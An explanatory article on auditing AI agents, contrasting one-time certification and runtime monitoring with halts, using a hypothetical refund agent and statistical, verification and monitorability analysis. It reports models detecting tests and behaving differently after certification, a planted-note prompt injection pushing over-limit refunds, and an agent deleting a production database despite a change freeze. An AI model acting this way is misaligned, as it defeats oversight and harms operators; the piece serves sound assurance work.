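# One-time certification and continuous monitoring with risk budgets and automatic halts as ways of auditing AI systems

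## Two ways to audit an AI system

An audit of an AI system uses evidence to assess whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, meets stated requirements. Auditors can do this once, usually before launch, and issue a certificate based on the result. Or the assessment can continue for as long as the system runs, with software that checks what the system does and stops it when it crosses a limit. Both practices are older than modern AI. Aviation authorities certify the organisations they oversee, and software engineers have long monitored programs after release.

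AI systems are especially hard to audit by one-time certification. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, points out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system may respond differently to the same input. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

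A hypothetical retailer lets an AI agent decide its customers' refund requests. An agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act as well as answer. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, and pays or refuses the refund. It decides 1,000 requests a day, and the retailer requires that it wrongly pay at most 1% of them, or ten a day on average.

### The refund agent, tested once

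Before launch, an auditor collects past requests whose right answers the retailer already knows, runs the agent on them and counts the wrong payments. According to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for turning test results into decisions about deployment, 299 trials without an error support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 299 trials with no wrong payment would be 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5%. An auditor who wants to allow for one mistake needs 473 requests. Both sample sizes are valid only if the trials are independent and the test requests resemble the ones the agent will meet in use.

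If the agent passes, the auditor can sign a certificate, a one-time statement that a system met stated requirements under stated conditions. In the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, "certification" refers only to statements by a third party, according to Gaia-X's *Certification*, an entry in the documentation of a European data project. A companion entry, Gaia-X's *Attestation*, repeats the standard's warning that such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

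A certificate's validity conditions are the facts it depends on. For the refund agent, they include the model version, the instructions in its prompt, the tools it can reach and the mix of requests. A retailer that starts selling concert tickets has changed the mix of requests, even if nobody has touched the software.

Intercom, which makes a customer-service agent, holds a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. In *What is AIUC-1*, Sigman (2026), who works for an audit firm, describes the procedure: choose the agents to assess, find and close gaps in policies and safeguards, test the agents against attacks and for faulty outputs, and have an independent auditor judge the evidence. Most organisations need four to eight weeks. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months if technical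 tests take place at least every three months. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, objects to the incentives, since the same company wrote the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The company's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict, because they would bear the losses if a certified agent failed.

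### The refund agent, watched throughout

Suppose the retailer now launches the agent under a monitor, a mechanism that observes a system in operation and assesses its behaviour. The monitor compares every refund with the order record and the refund policy, and raises an alarm when there are enough wrong refunds to suggest a rate above 1%. The alarm itself doesn't stop the agent, which keeps paying refunds until someone or something stops it. In an automatic halt, a rule stops the system without waiting for a human decision.

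One way to write such a rule is a risk budget, a fixed allowance of loss or error probability that a system uses up as it acts. The retailer could set aside a sum each month for wrongly paid refunds, deduct each one, and halt the agent when the sum is gone. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) moves the deduction to before the agent acts. Its control layer prices each proposed action and allows it only if the remaining reserve covers the price. Otherwise the agent falls back to a safer action, escalates the case or records a failure.

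Deciding whether a refund was wrong is often the hard part. A customer who claims that a parcel never arrived may be lying, and the retailer may find out weeks later or never. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, treat this as normal when auditing a system in operation. Because correct answers come late or not at all, the auditor cannot simply count violations and has to estimate the risk that the system is breaking its constraints, including how uncertain that estimate is. Some monitors have a verdict for such cases. In the design in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), "violated" leads to a pause, a rollback or an escalation, while "inconclusive" only advances a counter.

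*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes using the failure rate established in certification as the baseline for an onboard monitor. The monitor would switch the system to a fallback when conditions leave the range the certificate covered.

### Four practices that often run together

People use "continuous auditing" loosely, for at least four things that a company can buy, build or forget separately.

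| Practice | What happens | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-audit | An auditor repeats the assessment at set intervals | A fresh sample of test requests every year |
| Continuous monitoring | Software checks behaviour during operation and gives verdicts | A check of every refund against the order record |
| Automatic enforcement | A rule blocks an action or halts the system, with no human decision | The payment server rejects any refund above a fixed amount |
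| Emergency shutdown by a person | Someone with the authority to do so switches the system off | The head of customer service cuts the agent's access to payments |

New York City has the first without the others. Since July 2023 it has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and as Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, observes, the result then serves as evidence for up to a year. The scheme works on paper whether or not anyone looks at the tool in between. (The EU's AI Act, by contrast, asks for both an assessment and monitoring after launch where a system is high-risk.)

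*CURA* (2026) provides monitoring without enforcement for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It uses screenshots and other signals to estimate whether a task is going wrong, and raises an alarm early enough for someone to intervene. It also caps the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm. It does not change the agent's prompts or execution, so the task fails if nobody responds to the alarm.

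The payment server in the table, by contrast, blocks every refund above its ceiling, whatever the agent requests, and needs no estimate of the error rate. But it would pay every refund below the ceiling, even if half of them were wrong. *RATION* (2026) combines observation with enforcement more closely. Its monitor intercepts each tool call (a request by the agent to use a piece of software) and checks it against both single-call rules and running totals. The monitor blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. If a call would exceed a softer behavioural threshold, the monitor only pauses it while the agent reconsiders, then raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. After three such interventions the threshold is more than three times its original value, so it could not serve as the retailer's 1% limit.

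A person can shut the agent down without a monitor, for example after a phone call from the bank, but they need a switch that works. Srivastava gives no credit for human oversight if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action. Telling the agent to stop is not enough. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a company's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but nothing in the software enforced it.

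A system with both a monitor and a halt may still fail to stop when it should. Srivastava points out that monitoring shows whether a threshold has been crossed, but testing whether the safeguards work requires a drill in which someone deliberately forces a failure. The retailer would have to feed its agent some fake bad refunds and see whether the payments stop.

### What the audit is an audit of

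The auditor can examine the language model by itself, the deployed system with its tools and limits, or the organisation, and the results can differ sharply. Srivastava also works through a refund agent, with invented figures. Someone plants a note in the text the agent retrieves, and the note induces the agent to request a refund above its limit, while the agent's reply to the customer still looks fine. This happens in 3 of 20 trials. The company then adds an authorisation check on its own server, outside the model. In the retest the planted notes still produce improper requests, but none of 60 forced attempts ends in a payment. The check makes the system much safer without changing the model, at least as far as 60 attempts can show. They rule out a success rate above about 6%, which Srivastava accepts for a limited pilot but not for general release.

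An auditor who looked only at the replies would have passed the agent both times. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls mistakes like this abstraction errors, in which an auditor takes a correct finding about one part for a finding about the whole. A company may submit its best-behaved product while an internal tool with wider permissions goes unexamined. Or it may keep the model but change a filter, a prompt or a data source, so that the system in use is no longer the one the auditor saw. The paper argues for auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

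Standards differ in what they cover. Sigman explains that AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent deployment, while ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, applies to the organisation's policies and processes. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the AIUC-1 audit covered, because the standard does not define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses what to submit. Sources also define "audit" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and calls the combination with process reviews "assurance", whereas Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for an examination of activities, records, technologies and claims.

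Monitoring outputs covers only some of this. The retailer's monitor checks payments, so it misses customers whom the agent wrongly refuses and customers whose addresses the agent gives to strangers. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Checking refunds against orders covers part of functionality. Rao and colleagues also report that people who run monitors often cannot directly see the model's components, its reasoning or the data it uses. Refund records also don't show whether staff read the alarms they receive, but an auditor can find out by interviewing them.

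### What decides between them

Both approaches need a precise requirement before they can verify anything. For example, a rule against wrong payments must specify whether it covers a refund made outside the policy to calm an angry customer. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it was more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants than others as future reoffenders. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

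A certificate supports predictions about future cases while its validity conditions hold, which may not be long when another company supplies the model. Facchini audited four models for bias in September 2025. By the following September, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route, and the fourth, under the same name, showed a significantly different pattern of bias. A monitor's results are always current, but they cover only refunds the agent has already decided. Brundage and colleagues would therefore match the method to the speed of change, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, a new review after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring for behaviour and settings that can change from one day to the next.

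The two approaches also have different costs. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) rate audits of models as the most expensive kind and the quickest to go out of date, and audits of governance as the cheapest and most durable. Monitoring adds a cost to every transaction. It also relies on real failures, which lose the retailer money, as errors in a test do not. This seems the strongest reason not to rely on monitoring alone, and it matters more when a single failure can do more harm.

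An agent that fails its test before launch is held back until someone fixes it, but when a monitor finds a problem in operation, the retailer has customers waiting. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what the plan was after a monitor had found an anomaly. Srivastava's simple model multiplies the probability of detecting a failure by the probability of intervening in time and the probability that the intervention contains the failure. With probabilities of 90%, 80% and 80%, the product is about 58%, so about 42% of the expected harm remains, assuming that containment prevents all harm and that failures that are not contained are no worse than the rest. If the probability of intervening in time is zero, even perfect detection prevents no harm. This is the case when the refund agent's wrong payment is discovered only after the money has gone, although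 stopping the agent can still prevent the next loss.

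## What a one-time certificate can establish, and how it lapses

To certify the refund agent, an auditor needs a basis for predicting how it will handle future cases. This can be a mathematical proof about the model, tests on a sample of cases, or an inspection of documents, internals and working practices, and each supports a different kind of claim.

### Proof about a specified model

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the verification problem as showing that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X, where X is a region of possible inputs and ψ is a property the outputs should have. The software usually searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. Proving that no counterexample exists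 proves the property for every input in the region, including inputs that no customer will ever send. By comparison, a test covers a single input, and a monitor covers only the inputs the system receives in use.

A small example from the same paper shows how such a proof works and why it can fall short. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer of the network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so both results lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds them. The fastest method tracks only the range of each number, so it puts the sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. If the safety limit is 3, this method returns "unknown" even though the network is safe. It never confirms a false property, however. Better methods track how each number depends on the original inputs, or cut the input region into pieces and bound each one separately.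 Cutting the region into enough pieces settles the question, but the time required can grow exponentially. For networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of artificial neuron, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case quickly. Verifiers can also run out of memory, since a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs takes up about 4 GB before any calculation begins.

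Estimates of how large a network can be verified in practice differ widely. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the limit at a few thousand neurons, while *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, cites a verifier that can handle networks with 68 million nodes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe the whole problem as open. In the competition, a tool earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

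Rounding complicates these contests, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the computer running the network rounds them. Earlier contests allowed counterexamples a small margin of error, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could in principle mark both correct. In 2026 the organisers checked inputs against the exact specification and put near misses, where the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, in a separate class. They concede that the result for inputs very close to the boundary can still depend on how the network is run. A proof's validity therefore depends on the software that runs the network as well as the network itself.

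A proof can also fail because of a bug in the program that produced it, and a controller that meets its specification can still do its job poorly. *Vancomycert* lists the possibility of such a bug among its limitations, and adds that nobody had evaluated the trained network, since the aim was only to show that it could meet its specification.

For the refund agent, it is hard even to state what should be proved. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, it is natural to require that a program terminate, but it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. The rule "Never pay a customer who isn't owed a refund" doesn't describe a region of numbers. An auditor at the retailer could prove something narrower, that the payment server rejects any amount above its ceiling, because that check is ordinary code comparing two numbers. The proof wouldn't establish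 the error rate for payments below the ceiling.

### What 300 clean tests show

The auditor has to test the system to check the 1% limit. The 299 clean trials mentioned earlier follow from a general bound that Srivastava gives: after n independent tests without a failure, the tester can claim with confidence c that the failure rate is below 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n). For 300 tests and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.99%. At 1,000 refunds a day, the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about ten wrong payments a day.

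95% confidence means that an agent whose error rate is at or above the bound would get through 300 tests without an error at most 5% of the time. The 95% isn't the probability that this particular agent's error rate is below the bound, which also depends on the error rates such agents usually have.

| True error rate | Wrong payments a day | Chance of 300 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 97% |
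| 0.1% | 1 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 22% |
| 1% | 10 | 5% |
| 2% | 20 | 0.2% |

The test often rejects agents that meet the retailer's requirement. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, fails about 26% of the time, and one at half the permitted rate fails more than three times out of four. The longer test described earlier, with 473 cases and one mistake allowed, rejects the 0.1% agent only about 8% of the time.

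Developers whose agents fail will want to try again. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once if it is tested on ten fresh sets of 300 cases. A certificate that leaves out the earlier attempts is therefore much weaker evidence than its 95% confidence level implies.

All these figures assume independent tests. Testers often write a few templates and then vary them, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains, and a model that handles one variant tends to handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the auditor's 300 tests are worth about 158, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. (Kaur treats this as a rough guide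 and recommends modelling the correlation directly for the reported figure.)

What counts as one test also matters. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but nobody can work it out from the published numbers.

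A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is only limited evidence against the test prompts, because they are supposed to resemble attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Still, if failures cluster in requests that the test hardly ever samples, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

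Still, a tester can do things that someone who only watches outputs cannot, such as switching a safeguard off. Srivastava recommends running otherwise identical tests with the safeguard on and off, then comparing the highest plausible harm rate with it on to the lowest plausible rate with it off. The retailer would be unlikely to run that comparison on live payments.

### Why rare failures need huge samples

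The retailer can tolerate ten wrong refunds a day. For failures that kill people or ruin a company, the acceptable rate may be one in a million or one in a billion, and the number of tests becomes impractical. Bounding the rate below 0.1% already takes 2,995 clean tests, ten times as many as for 1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that a fault affecting one input in ten thousand may not appear even once in many thousands of runs. Until it does, the results look just like those of a system without the fault.

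Kaur measures how far a clean result should move someone's beliefs. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts them by a factor of only 1.3. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't double the odds of the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower is half that.

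Kaur proposes to get around this with a better search. Suppose a skilled team would elicit the harm in 90% of its campaigns against a dangerous model and in 10% of its campaigns against an acceptable one. A single campaign that finds nothing then shifts the odds by a factor of nine in favor of the model being acceptable, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. Kaur wants testers to measure the 90% figure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, but finds that almost no laboratory reports such a figure. A campaign also doesn't measure how often a failure occurs in ordinary use, which is what the retailer's limit applies to.

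Telling two similar failure rates apart takes many test cases, even when failures are common. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the approximate sample size as n = (z/d)² × p, where p is the expected failure rate, d is the deviation the tester can accept, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). With an expected rate of 0.5%, n is about 770 for a deviation of 0.5 percentage points and about 19,200 for a deviation of 0.1 points. The sample size grows with the inverse square of the deviation, so a deviation five times smaller requires 25 times as many cases.

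No test can reliably separate two close rates with only a few trials. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, applies a 1948 result that gives the smallest average number of trials any procedure needs to tell two rates apart. In one of Singh's robot simulations, the tester accepts bad events at a rate of 45%, the reference rate. Suppose the tester wants to certify a system at that rate with 95% probability, but a system at 46% with at most 0.625% probability. This takes about 4.62 units of evidence on a natural logarithmic scale. Results at 45% and 46% look almost the same, so each trial supplies only about d²/(2p(1 − p)), or 0.0002 units, where p is the reference rate and d is the difference between the two rates. Dividing the requirement by the exact yield per trial gives a minimum average of 22,942 trials, and Singh had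 allotted 40. The minimum falls to 5,747 if the rates differ by two percentage points, and to 56 if they differ by twenty.

The same formula applies to refunds. An auditor who wants to pass 95% of agents with a true error rate of 0.9%, and at most 5% of those at 1%, needs at least 50,700 cases on average, or seven weeks of the retailer's business.

The most demanding figure in common use comes from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour. *Bounding the Black Box* applies this figure to the camera system of a car's emergency brake. It sets the confidence level at 99% and proposes using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, to calculate the sample size in advance, but it doesn't do the calculation.

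If no test case fails, the number of cases n must satisfy (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which takes about 4.6 billion cases, or some 12,600 years of testing at the retailer's pace. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by at most √(ln(1/α)/2n), where α is the accepted 1% chance of being wrong. Setting this margin to 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ cases, 500 million times as many, even if none fails.

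The two numbers differ so much because the observed rate of a rare event varies little from sample to sample. In the formula with p above, the sample size needed for a margin as small as p therefore grows as 1/p. Hoeffding's inequality instead allows for the most variable case, an event that happens half the time, so the sample size it requires for the same margin grows as 1/p².

*Bounding the Black Box* extrapolates at one step to avoid needing an enormous sample. Its tool, RoMA, perturbs an image many times, records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely, and fits a normal distribution to these scores, after a transformation if necessary. The tail of the curve then gives the probability of an error. An error rate of one in a billion lies six standard deviations out, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data, so the estimate comes from the assumed shape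 of the curve. The paper acknowledges that the formal guarantee fails when the scores aren't normal, as often happens when language models read text with typing errors. In one such case the estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. This is impressive for an error rate near 6%, but the margin is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion. The paper then averages the results over many images and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average, which again requires an impossibly large sample.

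Even with enough images, the test would measure a rate per image, while the aviation limit is a rate per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if any misread image could cause a failure, the permitted rate per image would be about one in 10¹⁴. The procedure also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians that the network misses outright.

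*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines sampling with proof, a more promising approach for moderately rare failures. Suppose the retailer could prove that wrong payments occur only in disputed deliveries, which make up 10% of requests. Then 300 tests on disputed deliveries with no wrong payments would bound the error rate there at 1%, and the overall rate at 0.1%. Without the proof, the same overall bound would take nearly 3,000 tests.

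### What inspection adds

Singh observes that if two systems produce identical outputs, those outputs can't reveal that one of them has a dormant capability. If the refund agent holds a password to the customer database but has never used it, its payment record looks like that of an agent without the password. An auditor who reads the access settings can find the password in minutes.

Inspection also helps an auditor combine test results. Suppose a fraud filter misses 10% of bad refunds and a second check misses 20%. If they fail independently, 2% get past both. Without evidence of independence, Srivastava concludes only that between 0 and 10% do. The design documents may settle whether the checks fail independently, for example by showing that both send the request to the same language model.

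Aviation relies heavily on this sort of evidence. Under DO-178, a standard for airborne software, developers document a program's whole life in traceable steps, and reviewers read the source code and analyse the paths the program can take. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified this way, but its source dates from 2011. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software largely did what its requirements specified, but the requirements themselves were wrong, which tracing code back to requirements doesn't catch.

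A language model's decisions depend on billions of learned numbers and have no readable source code, so *Bounding the Black Box* replaces structural inspection with sampling. That seems right for the model but wrong for the rest of the system, where an auditor can still read the payment server's code and find out who can change the prompt. A sample of outputs is a poor substitute for either check. Inspection can't establish an error rate, though, because a company with perfect paperwork may still pay 5% of its refunds wrongly.

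### The argument that no finite audit is complete

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers a proof that no finite set of tests can show a system to be safe. Because there are infinitely many possible inputs, any finite audit leaves out at least one, x*. A system that acts safely on every input except x*, where it causes a catastrophe, would pass the audit despite being unsafe.

The theorem is correct, and it means that an auditor who has only test results cannot be certain about untested inputs. It seems devastating because Yao defines a system as safe only if no possible input leads to catastrophe. By that definition, neither 300 clean refunds nor 300 billion would prove the system safe.

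The retailer's requirement allows errors in up to 1% of cases. A statistical test can check this limit because the auditor draws the cases at random after the system is fixed, whereas in Yao's proof someone constructs the system after the audit in order to get past it. Any system that fails on more than 1% of the population has less than a 5% chance of handling 300 random cases without an error. A system that fails only on x* would probably pass if x* is very rare, but then it would also meet the 1% limit.

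Yao claims that impossibility results for perfect safety carry over to any positive error tolerance, which would threaten this reply. But the proof mistakenly treats the systems that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a tighter one, when the systems that meet the tighter tolerance are the subset. At a tolerance of 100%, for example, every system qualifies, yet the claimed theorem would put the share of qualifying systems at zero. Yao also describes three ways forward, one of which is to accept some risk and rely on testing and monitoring, with safety "statistical rather than provable".

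Proofs of the kind described above also survive, since they cover a whole region of inputs, including x* if it lies inside. Yao separately objects that verifying safety is coNP-complete, so it may take impractically long. But this concerns the hardest cases, and doesn't rule out proving that a payment server respects its ceiling.

A more practical worry is that the audit has missed an entire type of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, show how to quantify this risk. They build on a 1953 method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets belongs to a species they haven't seen. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably more to find. In the new version, a developer runs the system on cases drawn from real use and notes whether each failure is of a new kind.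 After every case, the method gives an upper bound on the probability that the next one will bring a new kind of failure. The developer stops testing when the bound is low enough, and the bound remains valid however often they check it. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the new bounds were tighter than those from the older method.

This answers the incompleteness argument about as well as tests can, but a bound of 0.1% would still allow the retailer about one failure a day of a kind the tests never found. The bound also limits only how often such failures happen, and they could be expensive.

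Yao's better reply is that problems don't occur at random. A capable system may seek out edge cases in pursuit of its objective, and an attacker may do the same. A sample of last month's refund requests may have been representative on the day of the auditor's test, but it stops being so once fraudsters discover a story that works.

### How a valid certificate lapses

A certificate lapses when one of its validity conditions stops holding. This can happen even if the agent has improved, because the auditor's evidence no longer applies to it. Under *Bounding the Black Box*, developers must certify again after any material update or change of domain, and a material shift in the environment immediately voids the certified failure rate.

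Model updates are the most obvious reason a certificate lapses. Facchini's audits of hiring models showed that a provider can change or withdraw a model within a year. An agent can also change without a new release, by modifying itself. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that behavioural tests certify a snapshot of such an agent, while its long-run safety depends on the learning process that produces later versions. The agent might keep performing well while responding less and less to correction, and a test of its current behaviour wouldn't detect this. The paper's evidence is a small synthetic study, with none yet from deployed systems. The retailer would face a mild form of this problem if its agent kept notes on past cases and consulted them.

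New tools can matter as much as a new model. If the retailer lets the agent issue store credit, the agent gains an ability that neither the 300 tests nor the proof about the ceiling on payments covered.

Drift can push the agent's error rate over the limit even if the retailer changes nothing. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 0.2% of ordinary requests and 6% of claims about lost parcels. While lost parcels make up 5% of requests, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.49%. If a courier strike raises their share to 20%, the rate becomes 1.36%. *Bounding the Black Box* uses the same kind of sum, weighting the failure rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs. A certificate that lists the separate rates should last longer than one that gives only the overall rate, because the retailer can recalculate the overall rate as the shares change. In this example, the agent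 reaches its limit when lost parcels make up about 14% of requests. Li and colleagues extend their method to test cases drawn from a different mix, as long as the difference is known. Neither approach helps with a kind of request that nobody sampled.

New attack methods are harder to allow for because nobody knows how often an attack will occur before someone invents it. Kaur distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings from one that avoids the underlying harm, and points to published attacks that succeed by rephrasing a request. *Bounding the Black Box* cites work in which small changes in the form of a request moved leading language models between refusing and complying at rates of 5–20%. Its own certificate covers random disturbances but excludes deliberate attacks. Kaur proposes that testers report how much better a model does against known types of attack than against types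 held back from the known set, which gives some idea of how it might handle new ones.

A system may also behave differently after an assessment because it, or someone with access to it, can tell that the assessment is over. Singh has worked out what that can cost, and the arithmetic applies to any rise in the error rate that begins after certification and that nobody checks for. Let p be the error rate without the change, v the rate with it, and H the number of cases that the certificate authorises without further inspection. Each of those cases adds v − p expected errors, but only if the system obtains its certificate. The expected excess is therefore

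H × (v − p) × (probability of certification).

Suppose the auditor's test passes 95% of agents whose true error rate is 1%, and the rate then rises to 5% over one day's 1,000 refunds. (This test must be more lenient than the 300-case test, which passes only 5% of such agents.) The expected excess is 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.95 = 38 wrong payments in a day, or almost 14,000 over a year.

Making the test stricter reduces this number only because fewer agents are certified. If an agent performs like a sound agent during assessment, any test that passes 95% of sound agents will also pass that agent 95% of the time. Singh took 48 assessments that a simulated banking agent had passed and continued each one twice with the same four tasks, once undisturbed and once under conditions that provoked violations. The agent committed no security violations in 191 completed tasks when undisturbed, and 96 in 192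 under the other conditions. Both sets of continuations started from the same passing records, so no analysis of those records could have told the two sets apart.

Postponing the certificate doesn't help if it still authorises the same number of cases. The retailer can authorise fewer, which is the reasoning behind certificates that expire automatically. It can lower the payment ceiling, so that each error costs less. Or it can keep checking after the certificate is issued and withdraw the agent's permission when the results turn bad. In Singh's experiments, this cut violations by about two thirds, partly because the agent completed fewer tasks.

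## Which requirements a monitor can check while a system runs

Checking a system after certification helps only if its behaviour can show whether it has broken a requirement. For some requirements, no record of behaviour can show this, however good the monitoring software is.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished record

An execution is the sequence of events that a system produces as it runs. For an AI agent, the natural events are its tool calls. *Soteria* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents, records each call as the tool, its arguments and its result. A refund might add two events to the record: a lookup of order 5512 that returns a delivery date, and a $40 payment that returns a receipt.

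A monitor is a function that takes the events so far and returns "violated", "satisfied" or "undecided". Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), define the verdict as "violated" if every possible continuation of those events breaks the requirement, "satisfied" if every continuation meets it, and "undecided" otherwise. No later event can therefore overturn a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied".

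The requirement "never refund the same order twice" is a safety property. If the system refunds order 5512 a second time, it permanently violates the requirement, even if the customer returns the money. After a million refunds without a repeat, the monitor's verdict is still "undecided", because the next refund could be a repeat. Formally, a requirement is a safety property if every execution that violates it begins with a finite sequence of steps after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement.

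"Every valid request is eventually paid" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. Any finite record can continue in a way that meets this requirement, because the agent may still pay however long a customer has waited. A monitor therefore can't establish from the record that the requirement has been violated. It can't establish that the requirement has been met either, because a later valid request may never be paid.

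A correct monitor must also stay at "undecided" forever on the requirement "valid requests are paid infinitely often". *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives a short argument for the opposite requirement, that an event happens only finitely often, and the same argument works here. A monitor that returned "satisfied" after a finite record would be wrong if the agent never paid anyone again, and one that returned "violated" would be wrong if the agent paid a valid request every day from then on.

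| Requirement | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund the same order twice | Yes | No |
| Pay valid request 4,817 eventually | No | Yes |
| Pay valid request 4,817 within 14 days | Yes | Yes |
| Pay every valid request within 14 days | Yes | No |
| Pay every valid request eventually | No | No |
| Pay valid requests infinitely often | No | No |

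The table assumes that requests keep arriving and that the agent can always pay later. If a refusal is final, the agent violates "pay every valid request eventually" as soon as it refuses a valid request.

Retailers want customers paid within a reasonable time, and setting a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. Treating each case as a finite execution also helps. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agents' tool calls, evaluates the whole finite run, and *MENTOR* (2026), which checks each call before it takes effect, can require an agent to meet obligations before it declares a task done. The retailer could forbid its agent to close a case until it has paid the refund or given a reason for refusing.

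Many requirements combine the two kinds. A classic theorem holds that every requirement on single executions consists of a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give a new, computer-checked proof in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. For "never refund an order twice, and eventually pay every valid request", a monitor can catch double refunds but not a valid request that is never paid. Researchers disagree about whether to call such mixtures "monitorable". Aceto and colleagues discuss the requirement that failure never occurs and success eventually comes. One definition counts it as monitorable because a failure, and so a verdict, always remains possible. Stricter definitions exclude it because a run with neither failure nor success violates the requirement, but a monitor can never detect the violation. A buyer told that a requirement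 is monitorable should therefore ask whether the monitor would catch every violation or only some.

No finite record can refute the retailer's 1% limit as a long-run average, because an agent that has wrongly paid half its refunds could make no more mistakes, and its average would eventually fall below 1%. "At most ten wrong refunds a day" is a safety property, but it is a different requirement. An agent with a true error rate of 0.9% meets the 1% limit, yet it would pay more than ten wrong refunds on about 29% of days. Writing such a rule also takes some care. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that the simplest temporal logics cannot express a rate over a rolling window because they cannot count. The retailer wants to know whether the agent's probability of error exceeds 1%, which requires a statistical test.

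### What stopping can enforce

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a mechanism can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a step that would break a rule.

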